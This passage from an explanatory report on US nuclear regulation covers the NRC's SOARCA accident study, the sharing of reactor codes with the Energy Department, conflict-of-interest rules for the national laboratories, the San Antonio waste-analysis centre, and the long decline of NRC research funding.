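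The third study grew out of security work. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC reassessed severe accidents and decided that some of its old estimates were too pessimistic to be useful. It began SOARCA in 2005, with Sandia as its main contractor, to produce best estimates of the consequences of such accidents and present them in a way the public would understand. Chang, Schaperow and colleagues (2012) published the final report in November of that year, under the same title as the draft.

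The SOARCA team studied a few accidents rather than adding up the risk from every one. It chose those with at least a one in a million chance per year, or one in 10 million if the containment would fail early or be bypassed. It also included one rarer accident at Surry because NUREG-1150 had found it important. The team then modeled each accident in detail with MELCOR and MACCS, using local weather, roads and evacuation plans.

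| | Peach Bottom | Surry |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of core damage per year, 1975 study | About 5 in 100,000 | About 5 in 100,000 |
| Chance of core damage per year, NUREG-1150 (including fires and earthquakes) | 2.8 in 100,000 | 6.6 in 100,000 |
| Start of the release, worst case of 1982 | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Start of the release, earliest SOARCA case | About 8 hours | About 3.5 hours |
| Early deaths, worst case of 1982 | 92 | 45 |
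| Early deaths, SOARCA | 0 | Essentially 0 |

The releases were also much smaller. In 1982, Sandia assumed that 45% of the core's iodine and 67% of its caesium escaped. According to the NRC, most of the SOARCA accidents released between 0.5% and 2%, and the worst released 16% of the iodine.

Much of the change comes from the new MELCOR calculation of a blackout at a plant like Surry. In it, a hotter pipe inside the containment fails soon after a steam generator tube bursts, so most of the radioactive material stays in the building. Analysts had long believed that such a blackout could burst a tube and send a large early release around the containment. The NRC did not claim that the new result would hold for every pressurized-water reactor.

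The team ran each accident twice, with and without successful emergency measures, such as the portable pumps and generators that plants had to buy after 2001. With the measures, only two of the accidents, both at Surry, still damaged the core. These runs relied heavily on the licensees, whose operators described what they would do and how long it would take. The team checked this with exercises and simulators but did not calculate how often operators would fail. The reductions in the table come from the runs without the measures, so they do not depend on those assumptions.

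### What the critics answered

Lyman, who worked on reactor safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, got an October 2010 draft of SOARCA under the Freedom of Information Act. He concluded that the NRC had meant to refute the old results but had confirmed them.

Lyman's main evidence was the toll among the roughly 5.5 million people living within 50 miles of Peach Bottom. The draft put their average chance of a fatal cancer at 160 in a million if the faster blackout happened, which comes to 880 deaths. The worst release in the 1982 study would have caused only about three times as many, and Lyman thought a factor of three meant little when the uncertainties were so large. He also objected that the NRC had again averaged over the weather, and that it had assumed 20% of the people between 10 and 20 miles away would leave without being told to. It had also never recalculated the worst accident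 in the 1982 study, a large pipe break with early containment failure. He wrote that there might be 10,000 deaths if bad weather multiplied the toll as much as it had in that study.

The NRC accepted part of this in the 2012 draft, noting that the gap between old and new cancer estimates narrows as the radius considered grows to 50 miles. It defended its approach by arguing that estimates of the likelier accidents are the most useful. It also reported that losing bridges and traffic signals in an earthquake would not change the cancer risk much, because most of the dose comes years later, when people return to lightly contaminated land.

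Both sides had a point, but about different measures. The finding that hardly anyone would die early is a real change, and Lyman did not dispute that the accidents would unfold more slowly, which was the reason for it. He was right that SOARCA had changed much less for later cancers over a wide area. The 880 deaths would also be hard to detect, because cancer kills about 11,000 people a year in a population of that size, at the national rate the NRC used. But because the NRC left out the worst accidents as so unlikely, it could not use SOARCA to show that their consequences had been exaggerated.

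In March 2011, when the study was nearly finished, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Three reactors melted down in station blackouts much like the ones the NRC had chosen for Peach Bottom. The accident supports the NRC's choice, but it also showed a limit of the study. SOARCA analyzed one reactor at a time, and the crews at Fukushima had to cope with several failing together.

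### When the regulator and the company share a code

All of these codes were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water. Companies now want to license reactors cooled by helium, liquid sodium or molten salt, and the NRC's codes can't model some of what happens in them. Some of the codes would need little work to adapt, but others would need extensive work.

The Energy Department already had newer codes, which its Nuclear Energy Advanced Modeling and Simulation programme (NEAMS) develops partly to help companies design and license such reactors. In 2019 the NRC's staff proposed using both its own codes and the Department's for the accidents a plant must be designed to withstand. For accidents that melt or badly damage the fuel, it would keep MELCOR, because the Department had no equivalent. Dalton (2019), in *DOE And NRC Share Expertise To Speed Up Development Of Advanced Reactors*, reported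 an October 2019 agreement to give the NRC access to the Department's codes and supercomputers. According to NEAMS's *DOE and NRC Collaborate on Advanced Reactor Codes to Accelerate Regulatory Review*, the NRC published its design for the combined set, the Comprehensive Reactor Analysis Bundle, in 2020.

Money was a large part of the reason. The Department and its laboratories offered the codes and help with them for free. The NRC's staff also thought that learning to use them would help if the agency's own code budget were cut.

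An applicant could easily choose the same codes as the NRC, but the staff wrote that the agency could stay independent "even if the codes are exactly the same and yield the same results". In their view, independence depends on people who understand a code's assumptions, know which experiments support it and can see how its results change with the inputs. The NRC has such people and can call on outside experts. It also reviews the whole design, and the code is only one part of the safety case.

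When the NRC and the company use the same code, the NRC can still build its own model of the plant, choose harsher accidents and test inputs the company would prefer not to test. It would probably catch most errors of judgement, but it would be much less likely to catch an error in the code itself. Suppose each of two unrelated codes has a one in 20 chance of containing a serious error that makes a reactor look safer than it is. The chance that both do is one in 400, but with a single shared code it remains one in 20.

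Real codes are never wholly unrelated, so the loss is smaller than this. NuScale's code and TRACE both drew partly on RELAP5. Sharing codes with the industry was not new. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Accident Analysis* explains that the lab supplies SCALE's results to both the NRC and the industry. The NRC also developed a code for cracks in pipes jointly with the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund.

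Validation is a greater worry because the staff's plan assumed that the Energy Department, whose job includes promoting these reactors, would test its own codes against existing experiments. The department would then produce both the codes and much of the evidence that they work. The NRC could review that evidence, but this would not let it decide which tests to run, a power its predecessors lacked in 1971. The staff also warned that in fields with few experts, such as molten salt, there might not be enough people without conflicts of interest to work for the NRC and the industry at the same time.

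In April 2020 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised a different objection, calling it "premature" to concentrate on linking the Department's codes to the NRC's. The detailed new codes still needed a great deal of validation and very powerful computers, and the committee doubted that a regulator would need so much detail if the reactors were as safe as their designers claimed. *Review of Advanced Reactor Computer Code Evaluations* (Furstenau, 2021) still listed the combined set among the plans of the Office of Research, which Furstenau directed.

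The committee wanted the NRC to maintain its own codes and expertise, and to work backwards from the largest plausible release of radioactive material. If even that release would do little harm outside the site, the NRC would not need to model the accident in detail. For a small reactor with a large safety margin, an NRC engineer might be able to show this with a simple program that the company had not used.

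## Conflict of interest when the laboratory's owner is also a licensee

When NRC engineers can check a design with a simple program, they do not have to worry about who else a laboratory works for. But the NRC still depends on laboratories with other customers for most of its research. In a brochure on reactor safety, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State (PNNL, 2023) describes its "fundamental mission" as serving the Energy Department, the NRC and the nuclear industry.

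Since 1978, Congress has required the NRC to ask whether a contractor's other work could bias its advice. This requirement rarely caused problems for the laboratories until the Energy Department, which owns them, began applying to the NRC for licences.

### The test in section 170A

Congress added section 170A to the Atomic Energy Act in November 1978. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Conflicts of interest relating to contracts and other arrangements* (2017), takes the NRC through up to three steps:

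1. Anyone who wants to do research, evaluation or technical support for the NRC must first disclose all relevant information about a possible conflict of interest.
2. The NRC may sign only if it finds that a conflict is unlikely, or that conditions in the contract have avoided it.
3. If a conflict exists and no condition can avoid it, the NRC may waive the bar. It must decide that signing is in the best interests of the United States, and it must add conditions that mitigate the conflict.

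A conflict of interest arises when a contractor's other activities or relationships may keep it from giving impartial, technically sound or objective advice, or when the contract may give it an unfair advantage over its competitors. With the laboratories, the NRC has worried mainly about biased advice.

Under the NRC's purchasing rules, set out in *Organizational Conflicts of Interest*, the test is whether the contract might put the company in a position "where its judgment may be biased". NRC staff do not have to show that anyone has slanted a result, and a company's reputation for resisting temptation does not count in its favour.

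The rules give examples about an imaginary ABC Corporation. If ABC is analysing a component for a reactor manufacturer, it will not normally get an NRC contract for a similar analysis. If one division works for licence applicants, another cannot help the NRC review such applications, because the NRC looks at the company as a whole. If ABC has just analysed leaks for the NRC at one of a utility's sites, it must wait a year before doing the same work for that utility at another site.

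The relative value of the contracts also matters. A company finishing a $5 million NRC contract may seek a $100,000 job moving spent fuel for a utility involved in that contract, because the work is different and the sum is relatively small. But a company with a $100 million turbine contract at a plant would not normally get a $75,000 contract to help the NRC inspect it, because its private work would be worth more than 1,300 times as much as its NRC work.

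The NRC limits waivers to work that is vital to its programme and that only a conflicted contractor can do satisfactorily. Its staff must also be able to neutralise the conflict through contract terms, technical review or supervision. The executive director grants the waiver, and the NRC must make the justification public.

The NRC wrote these rules for commercial contracts and left agreements with other federal agencies to separate procedures. In practice, it held the laboratories to the same standards, according to *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories* (Callan, 1998), a paper the NRC's executive director sent to the commissioners. The agency had never written a version of section 170A specifically for the laboratories.

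### Why the test seldom got in the way

For more than 20 years the laboratories did most of the NRC's research and technical assistance, and section 170A seldom limited that work. Callan attributed this to the NRC's lack of general authority to regulate the Energy Department. A laboratory that studied a utility's reactor vessel was not helping the NRC decide anything about the department, which owned the laboratory.

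The Department had an interest in nuclear power succeeding, and Congress had broken up the AEC because of the same kind of interest. But the NRC's staff applied the test to specific stakes, such as a licence that the contractor or its owner wanted, and not to a general wish to see the technology succeed. Section 170A could support a stricter reading, since it refers to any "activities or relationships" that might affect a contractor's advice, though that reading would have put nearly all laboratory work in question. The NRC had no alternative for some of that work.

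By the late 1990s the Department was itself an applicant to the NRC. It wanted licences to store spent fuel in Idaho and to take over a Colorado utility's spent-fuel store, and it was seeking approval of a system for moving spent fuel between casks. It also had plans for a central storage site. In November 1997 the two agencies agreed to a two-year pilot programme in which the NRC would simulate regulating six to ten of the Department's facilities, to see whether it should actually regulate them.

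Commercial work was growing at the same time, because Congress had told the laboratories to pass government technology on to companies. The utilities' Electric Power Research Institute had asked Oak Ridge to calculate how neutrons travel through a reactor. The laboratories had turned down similar requests before.

The Department's license applications posed a particular problem because it controlled the laboratories. Section 205 of the 1974 Act gives the NRC a right to use the laboratories, but the Department kept the right to approve all work its operators did for other customers. It could also assign the operators new work that clashed with an NRC project. If the NRC hired a laboratory to review one of the Department's applications, the applicant could therefore approve and monitor the reviewer's work.

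### What may stay at the laboratories

Callan's staff concluded that the NRC could keep using the laboratories to train its staff, run examinations for reactor operators, collect data without analysing them and study commercial power reactors. The laboratories could also review a company's application, provided that the Department had no organisational relationship with the company and was not subject to the rules at issue.

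Unless the NRC granted a waiver, no Department laboratory could review the Department's own applications, and no one bound by a set of NRC rules could help the agency interpret those rules or apply them to others.

#### The debris from Three Mile Island

The Department of Energy decided to build a dry store at its Idaho site for the canisters of damaged fuel from the Three Mile Island reactor core, and applied to the NRC for a licence. The NRC office handling the application asked Pacific Northwest to help with the safety review and Oak Ridge to help write the environmental impact statement.

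Both laboratories disclosed their other work in January 1997. Pacific Northwest had not worked directly on the Idaho storage facility, but its staff had supported several of the Department's other dry-storage projects. They also sat on a Department working group that identified technical problems in storing the Department's spent fuel. As reviewers for the NRC, they might therefore have had to judge solutions to problems on which they were advising the applicant.

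Part of Oak Ridge's difficulty was that subsidiaries of Lockheed Martin ran both it and the Idaho laboratory at the time. Oak Ridge replied that the people it would use had no direct association with the Idaho subsidiary. The NRC's lawyers still treated the two subsidiaries as one organization, as they would have treated two divisions of the same company. Some of Oak Ridge's staff had also reviewed the Department's broader environmental study of spent fuel, which the NRC would now have to assess.

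The NRC gave the work to the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses in San Antonio instead of either laboratory. When it needed help reviewing the Department's system for moving fuel between casks, it first approached Pacific Northwest but gave that work to the Center too.

The laboratories' engineers might well have been impartial, and the NRC did not claim otherwise. But an applicant's right to approve its reviewer's work is hard to defend before a licensing board, and no disclosure by the engineers could have removed that right.

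#### Rules that bind the owner too

The ban on helping with shared rules reached further, because it could apply even where the Department had no connection with the applicant. The NRC had hired the Idaho laboratory to help review applications for non-power reactors, the small research and test reactors found mostly at universities. If the NRC began to regulate the Department's own research reactors under the same rules, the Department could cite decisions on university reactors for its own reactors. Idaho would then have a reason to advise the NRC that a university did not need a certain backup system, even though the Department had no stake in that university's application.

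Some of the NRC's computer codes presented the same problem. Oak Ridge had developed SCALE for the agency in the late 1970s, and by 1998 it had about 250,000 lines of code and 4,200 pages of documentation. The Department and private companies also used it. If the NRC used SCALE to check one of the Department's applications, it would be relying on a program that the applicant's laboratory maintained. Callan's staff saw the risk but wrote that no one else had comparable expertise in the code.

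### Idaho's agreement with ARC

On 28 July 2026 ARC Clean Technology (2026) announced an agreement with Battelle Energy Alliance, which operates Idaho National Laboratory. ARC is developing the ARC-100, a 100-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor, and wants to build the first one at the laboratory. The laboratory's staff will help with design, materials, computer modelling, irradiation tests, commissioning and operation. They had already worked with ARC on fuel design, probabilistic risk assessment and its dealings with the NRC.

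Section 170A governs whom the NRC may hire, so it does not prohibit a laboratory from making such an agreement. Nothing in ARC's announcement suggests a breach. A conflict-of-interest question would arise only if the NRC wanted to buy related work from Idaho, and the answer would depend on several facts.

The most important factor is what the NRC wanted to buy. If it asked Idaho to review ARC's risk assessment, the laboratory would be judging work it had helped to produce, and the purchasing rules list evaluating one's own products or services as a source of conflict. Advice on another company's sodium-cooled reactor might also be a problem, because that company would compete with a client of the laboratory. A study of ageing pipes in water-cooled plants would probably not create a conflict.

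The NRC could still use SAPHIRE, Idaho's program for calculating accident probabilities, to check ARC's figures. But NRC staff would have to build and run the model themselves, and they would need to consider whether the people at Idaho who maintain the program were also advising ARC.

The NRC would also want to know how much the work is worth to Idaho. ARC announced no total, and separate task statements will set the funding for each piece of work. A small contract for irradiating samples would matter less than years of paid support for a reactor on the site.

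The conflict of interest also depends on whether the Department or the NRC would approve the first ARC-100, and ARC did not say which would. If the Department approved it, the NRC might have no application to review at first. But ARC would probably use the reactor's operating record to support later applications elsewhere, and Idaho's staff would have helped to create that record. If the NRC licensed it, Idaho could host the reactor and might help to operate it, which would put the laboratory close to the position of an applicant.

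Finally, the NRC would have to decide whether another laboratory could do the review. Battelle also runs Pacific Northwest and part-owns the company that runs Oak Ridge, so the NRC would need to check for common control, as it did with Lockheed Martin. The Department's own ties to ARC are harder to avoid. It must approve each task that Idaho does for ARC, and it has given ARC an award under its programme for demonstrating advanced reactors. Callan's staff had allowed laboratories to review a company's application only where the Department had no organisational relationship with the company. That rule would exclude all of the Department's laboratories if funding a design and approving work on it count as such a relationship, but otherwise it might exclude only Idaho.

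The narrower reading is more practical because it would let the NRC hire Sandia or Argonne. But it leaves out the Department's interest in a design it is paying for. That interest mattered less in practice in 1998, when Callan's staff could list research on commercial power reactors among the safe kinds of work without saying much about new designs.

### Four remedies

Callan's staff expected conflicts to become common if the NRC went on to regulate the Department. They considered four remedies.

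| Remedy | Main benefit | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Grant waivers, one at a time or for a whole class of work | The NRC keeps its existing teams and facilities and needs no new legal authority | Frequent waivers would damage the policy's credibility and create a softer standard for the Department; some cases would not qualify |
| Ask Congress to change the definition of a conflict | The NRC gets more freedom to use the laboratories | Congress might see no need; a looser law might weaken the NRC's independence |
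| Set up a new federally funded research centre, or expand the one in San Antonio | The NRC gets experts whose outside work it controls | Federal procurement officials discourage new centres; the expertise could take years to build, and some specialists would lack full-time work |
| Control all work at one of the Department's laboratories | The NRC avoids conflicts and gets ready-made experts | The Department might refuse; no single site has the necessary range; Congress or the NRC might have to change existing rules |

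The staff thought a dedicated centre offered the best chance of avoiding conflicts as long as the NRC licensed only a few of the Department's activities. If it came to license many more, they thought Congress would probably have to change the law.

Buildings were the main obstacle to replacing the laboratories. The NRC did much of its work on irradiated materials in hot cells at two of the laboratories, and it shared the operating costs with the Department. The staff estimated that new hot cells would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Renting commercial ones would not necessarily have avoided a conflict of interest, because their owners would also hold NRC licences.

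### Who else could do the work

The staff then identified 28 technical areas in which the laboratories might have a conflict if the NRC regulated the Department, and advertised for firms and universities that could do the work instead. Callan's successor, Travers, reported in a follow-up paper, *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories* (1999), that 72 of them had sent in 215 statements of their capabilities.

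NRC specialists found at least one capable alternative in 24 of the 28 areas, all except digital control systems, fire protection, radiation damage and fuel behaviour. They also found nobody outside the laboratories who could test highly irradiated materials for cracking.

Two of the gaps were in radiation damage and fuel behaviour, fields where the laboratories' experiments had mattered most to the NRC. In radiation damage, the subject of Oak Ridge's research on vessel steel, none of the five companies that responded had facilities for testing irradiated samples. In fuel behaviour, which covers work like Argonne's on cladding, one of the five companies in that area had the technical ability, but the NRC ruled it out because the company was doing similar work for licensees.

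The figure of 24 also overstates how easily the NRC could have avoided conflicts by leaving the laboratories. In 23 of those areas, at least some of the companies or universities had potential conflicts, usually because they worked for the Department or for licensees. In seven areas, every capable source had a potential conflict. One of the seven was nuclear criticality safety, the prevention of accidental chain reactions, where all the companies that responded could do the work and all had long histories at the Department's sites.

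| Result of the 1998 search | Technical areas |
|---|---|
| At least one capable source without an apparent conflict | 17 |
| Capable sources, all with potential conflicts | 7 |
| No suitable source | 4 |

The NRC therefore had an alternative with no apparent conflict in about 60% of the areas. This figure is rough because the staff judged only the firms that answered the advertisement and relied mostly on what those firms wrote. With a closer look, the staff might have cleared some of the firms with potential conflicts or found problems at others. Many of the respondents had fewer than 100 employees, so one large NRC project could have used up such a firm's capacity.

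This fits the findings of the 2010 audit and is better evidence than the audit, because the NRC's own specialists judged what the firms could do. Both suggest that the NRC could have moved much of its analysis and paperwork to private firms, but that work on irradiated materials would have been much harder to move.

Travers proposed to keep using waivers, the first remedy on Callan's list. He also suggested contracting with several firms at once, so that the NRC could give each task to one without a conflict. If more searches failed, the NRC could grant waivers for whole classes of work, expand the San Antonio centre or go to Congress.

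The pilot did not lead to general NRC regulation of the Department, but Congress amended the law anyway in 2005 to let the NRC contract with the Department, or with the operator of one of its facilities, even if nothing can mitigate the conflict. The NRC only has to find that "adequate justification exists." The provision was still in the U.S. Code in July 2026.

Congress kept the definition of a conflict but made an exception for one group of contractors. A private firm with the same conflict would still have to accept conditions that mitigate it. The exception is the softer standard that Callan's staff had worried about. It makes sense when the work needs a hot cell that nobody else has, since the alternative may be no data. It is harder to justify for reviewing an application, which a firm or the NRC's own staff can often do. Congress did not distinguish between these cases or define an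 adequate justification.

### A centre of the NRC's own

By the time Callan wrote, the NRC had spent a decade on the third remedy, for a single project. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Department to develop a deep underground repository for spent fuel and other highly radioactive waste, and the NRC to decide whether to license it.

The NRC expected the work to take 20 years or more, with the Department as the applicant throughout. The Department controlled the national laboratories and was paying the best-qualified ones to work on the repository. Many of the NRC's private contractors were winning large contracts from the same programme. Based on earlier cases, the NRC also expected a licensing board to be strict about conflicts of interest. An adviser with ties to the applicant could have weakened the NRC's whole case, even if the advice was sound.

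In October 1987 the NRC hired Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) to run the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses (CNWRA) as a federally funded research centre. Unlike Sandia and Oak Ridge, the centre is sponsored by the NRC, which assigns its work directly and controls what it may do for anyone else, so the applicant has no say in either.

Its charter limited it to providing "sustained high quality technical assistance and research" for the NRC's high-level waste programme under the 1982 Act. Chilk (1991), in *Staff Review of the Use and Need for Continued Sponsorship of the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses*, recorded the commissioners' decision to extend the contract by five years and to look for other NRC programmes that could use its skills. The charter still limited what the NRC could send there in 1998. The storage cases involving the Department qualified because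 they were related to the waste programme, but Callan's staff wrote that the vast majority of the work at the laboratories would not qualify.

#### Yucca Mountain

In 1987 Congress told the Department to study only one site for the repository, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The centre's early work dealt as much with regulation as with geology. *System Engineering in the Regulatory Environment* describes a key task as helping the NRC develop a systematic way to define and carry out its regulation of the repository.

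Nevada opposed the project. The Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal* lists its objections, which included water seeping into the site, earthquakes, volcanoes and the chance that people would one day dig into it. The centre ran experiments relevant to some of these problems. According to a brochure on CNWRA, its engineers built small models of tunnels in jointed rock and shook them repeatedly to see whether they would stay stable in earthquakes. Its geologists used layers of sand over a softer material to reproduce how the ground deforms, and studied the Nopal uranium district in Mexico, where natural deposits offered clues to how contaminants might spread from buried waste over very long periods.

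The Department applied for a licence on 3 June 2008. The Obama administration later halted the project, citing Nevada's opposition, and the NRC has stopped work on the application. The NRC therefore never used the centre's advice to make a final licensing decision, where it had most expected the centre's independence to matter. The centre's record is good evidence that a regulator can avoid a conflict by setting up its own centre, but much weaker evidence on whether the centre's conclusions would have differed from a laboratory's.

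#### After the repository

Without the repository, the centre lost its main source of money. The Nuclear Waste Fund had paid for most of the work, and the NRC received its last appropriation from the fund in the 2011 budget year. An audit of the centre's contract by the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2023) describes what followed.

The NRC's lawyers got around the charter by using a federal purchasing exception that lets agencies award work without competition to preserve essential research capabilities. From 2014 the NRC used a separate contract for work outside the charter that suited the centre's special skills. The centre helped with earthquake reviews after Fukushima, environmental reviews of uranium sites, fire risk and changes to power reactor licences. It also helped prepare the environmental impact statement for a proposed spent-fuel store in New Mexico, according to SwRI.

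This did not replace the lost income. SwRI (2012) valued that year's five-year renewal at almost $76 million, or about $15 million a year. SwRI announced that the next renewal, in 2018, was worth at most $52 million over five years, or about $10 million a year. For the contract signed in March 2023, Federal Compass' *Enterprise Wide Contract for the Operation of the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses*, a commercial record of federal awards, showed a ceiling of $10.6 million for the first three years, or about $3.5 million a year. A second contract, for work outside the charter, had a ceiling of $4.3 million. The NRC may have raised these ceilings since, but the trend is clearly downward.

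In October 2021 the institute told the NRC that it had been running the centre at a loss for several years. The centre lost $600,000 in the 2021 budget year and $1.5 million in 2022. Over the next few months the two sides reorganised the centre and cut its costs. The institute also said that the NRC owed it $599,414 for 89 completed tasks, some dating back to 2011. The NRC had asked it to hold back the final invoices because the agency lacked staff to close out the contracts. Full payment would have covered less than a third of the two years' losses.

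The inspector general's auditors concluded that the NRC had met the legal requirements for keeping the centre. But the losses bear out the doubts Callan's staff raised in 1998 about whether the NRC could give specialists in every field enough work to employ them full-time. At Oak Ridge or Sandia, the Department's much larger budget keeps many of those specialists employed between NRC projects, but that funding also creates the conflict of interest.

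The centre has responded partly by finding other clients. Its staff have reviewed or developed safety assessments for waste sites in Sweden, France, Japan, Korea and the United Kingdom, according to SwRI, and advised Finland's regulator on a repository. SwRI's *Engineering and Technical Support for Risk-informed License Applications* now advertises the centre to companies that operate nuclear facilities as well as to regulators. By 2024 the centre was part of the institute's chemistry and chemical engineering division, and SwRI (2024) was inviting new inquiries.

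Foreign work should cause the NRC little difficulty, since it does not regulate those sites. Work for American operators could raise the same questions as Idaho's work for ARC, but at the centre the NRC can refuse outside work that conflicts with its own, which it cannot do at a laboratory whose owner wants the work done. Refusing work will become harder if the centre comes to need the outside income to survive.

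The NRC renewed the charter contract for the seventh time in March 2023, for one year with four one-year options. If it exercises all four, the contract will run until 29 March 2028. Before extending it again, the NRC must review whether it still needs a centre of its own and whether anyone else could meet that need.

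## Budgets, staff and the Energy Department's growing role in approving reactors

The NRC's payments to the San Antonio centre have shrunk, and so has the rest of its research budget. When a regulator stops paying for contracted laboratory work, it keeps the reports, the codes and its own staff, but the test rigs and the people who ran them stay available only if someone else funds them. At the national laboratories, that funder is usually the Energy Department, which now also wants a larger role in approving new reactors.

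### Research spending since 1975

For the 1977 budget year, the NRC asked the White House budget office for $143.3 million for research. The office cut this to $122.4 million, and in April 1976 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy recommended restoring the difference. *S3107 Nuclear Regulatory Commission Appropriation Authorization* (1976), a White House file on the bill that went to President Ford, gives these figures. Research made up 52% of the spending the bill authorised for the agency. But an authorisation only permits spending, and the budget office advised Ford to sign, expecting the appropriations committees to provide less.

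The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research programme cost $52 million in 1975, $209 million at its peak in 1981 and about $108 million in 1986, according to *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*, an appendix to a 1986 National Research Council report. By 2021, the commission's Office of Research had about $41.5 million for contracts and funding for 197 staff, according to *NRC, EPRI Renew Co-Op Research Agreement* (Weiss, 2021).

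The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* lists research spending separately for reactors, spent fuel, users of radioactive materials and decommissioning. Together, these areas had $66 million for research in 2026, and the NRC requested $55 million for 2027. These sums include salaries, which the 1981 and 1986 figures apparently do not. Licensing and inspection, which involve few contracts, cost the NRC about $235,000 per post. At that rate, the 141 research posts requested for 2027 would cost about $33 million, leaving about $22 million for contracts. The same calculation leaves about $28 million for 2026.

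| Budget year | Amount | In 2021 dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $52 million | $260 million | Contracts |
| 1977 | $143 million | $640 million | Authorised spending, including staff |
| 1981 | $209 million | $620 million | Contracts |
| 1986 | $108 million | $270 million | Contracts, as planned |
| 2021 | $41.5 million | $41.5 million | Contracts |
| 2026 | $28 million | $23 million | Contracts, estimated from the enacted budget |
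| 2027 | $22 million | $17 million | Contracts, estimated from the budget request |

The conversions use the consumer price index and assume 3% annual inflation after 2025. The price adjustment that the academies applied to the utilities' research would change the 1975 and 1981 figures by about 6% or less. The rise from 1975 is probably exaggerated, because the NRC's estimate for 1976 was already about $111 million.

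The fall after 1981 is much too large to be explained by differences in definitions. Adjusted for inflation, the NRC had about one-fifteenth as much for research contracts in 2021 as in 1981. Research also shrank as a share of the agency's budget, from about half of the authorised budget in 1977 to almost a third in 1986 and about 6% of the 2027 request.

A regulator does not need to keep spending at the 1981 rate. That year's budget included an entire test reactor, and some of the questions it paid to answer remain settled. But licensees also have a reason to want less research, because the NRC charges them for most research on operating plants through annual fees. It expects to recover $756 million of its $892 million budget for 2027 from fees. Licensees benefit from some of the research, as they did from the looser vessel limits, but they also pay for the rest.

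### What the cuts of the 1980s took

The NRC's research budget fell by about $101 million between 1981 and 1986. Idaho received 39% of the budget in 1981 and was to receive less than 18% in 1986, a loss of at least $62 million, or about 60% of the whole cut. Much of the money had gone to the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor, the NRC's most expensive research item of that decade, and the NRC ended the programme.

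There was a good argument for spending less on large pipe breaks, because the accident at Three Mile Island had begun differently. The NRC moved money into research on more complicated accidents, melting cores and the strength of containments, and doubled its research on risk assessment. Sandia did much of this work. Its funding stayed at about $24 million a year, and its share of the programme rose to 20%.

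Other subjects lost funding without any such argument. The NRC cancelled all its research on advanced reactors and cut back on waste management, earth sciences and the health effects of radiation. Funding for universities was to fall from about $9 million in 1981 to about $3 million in 1986. By then, all the large American test facilities for the kinds of reactor in commercial use were due to close.

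No other organization took over the work. The Energy Department planned to spend about $182 million on civilian nuclear research in 1986, at least 70% of it on advanced reactors. It had about $50 million for the safety of water-cooled reactors, but most of that was for decommissioning the Idaho test reactor and for removing and studying the damaged core at Three Mile Island. The utilities' Electric Power Research Institute spent about $65 million on nuclear research in 1985, perhaps a third of it on safety.

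The NRC kept the data, and analysts still use the Idaho experiments to check its codes. But the NRC lost the means to run the next large test and a head start on advanced reactors. When companies began to bring it advanced designs, it turned to the Energy Department's codes, partly because none of its own could fully model them.

The Department's nuclear budget is now far larger than the NRC's research budget. In 1986 the Department planned to spend less than twice as much on civilian nuclear research as the NRC did on safety research. In its *Budget in Brief*, the Department requested $1.55 billion for nuclear energy in 2027, about 28 times the NRC's request for research. The two ratios do not compare quite the same things, but the gap is now large enough to give laboratory managers more reason to please the Department than the NRC.

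### The 1986 report

The National Research Council's *Revitalizing Nuclear Safety Research* (1986) declined to say how much the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) should spend on research. Senior NRC staff had told the study committee that the budget was "grossly inadequate" but probably still included a little unnecessary spending. The committee thought the government should keep funding safety research and industry should fund and conduct more of it. But it expected more money to do little good until the NRC managed its research better.

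*Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research*, the management chapter of the National Academies' report, gives the committee's detailed criticisms. In 1974 the Senate had wanted the regulator to have its own expert research managers, but by 1986 fewer and fewer of the senior staff in the Office of Research had ever done research. The decline seemed to speed up after the NRC merged the office with the one that wrote its standards, and people from the standards side gradually took over research management. The committee suggested separating the two offices again and hiring experienced researchers, if necessary on two-year leave from other jobs.

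Researchers and licensing staff communicated mostly through formal memoranda. Licensing staff complained that the Office of Research paid for a lot of work but did little to explain what the results meant. The laboratories complained that the two offices were not working together. The committee wanted staff from the two offices to meet every week. It also found almost no research on human error, seven years after operators' mistakes had made the accident at Three Mile Island much worse. It concluded that the NRC was not connecting its annual budget to any long-term plan.

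The committee thought the laboratories did good work and had some of the best people in the world, but it objected that they received more than 80% of the money out of habit. The NRC had never decided that the best people and proposals were all at the laboratories. It could transfer funds to a federal laboratory easily, while a contract with a university could take months of paperwork. Using the laboratories also avoided any appearance of a conflict of interest with industry. Twelve years later, the NRC's staff warned that the laboratories had a conflict of interest of their own, through the Energy Department.

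The committee also believed that Congress had barred the NRC from building its own research facilities. The 1974 Act contains no such ban, but the NRC acted much as if it did.

The committee's two main proposals about the laboratories were fair competition among laboratories, universities and private firms, and a study of whether to consolidate the NRC's laboratory work in fewer places. Congress might even turn a laboratory into a centre run by government and industry, like the Health Effects Research Institute, which the Environmental Protection Agency and industry run together. Competition would give the NRC more suppliers to choose from. Consolidation would make it a more important customer at one laboratory and keep a stronger team together, but it would also make the NRC more dependent on that team. A small research budget makes it harder to choose between them, because it may not support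 several competing groups with expensive equipment.

The NRC kept relying on the laboratories. In 2010 its inspector general's auditors were still finding that NRC offices could not explain why they had chosen a laboratory.

### The advisers' reviews

Congress required the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to report every year on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety research programme. The committee's eighth report, *Review and evaluation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Safety Research Program*, covered the 1986 and 1987 budgets. The committee had warned repeatedly that shrinking support was endangering the programme, though it could not say what the right level would be.

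The National Research Council's committee saw no sign that these reviews had any effect. Congress no longer seemed to use them, and the advisers had asked to stop. The committee recommended a separate panel that would include people from industry, whom the NRC did not allow on the Advisory Committee. The advisers still went on reviewing the research. *Safety Research Program* (1999), an NRC transcript, records a meeting on the final draft of their report for 2000, and they were still issuing reviews in 2020.

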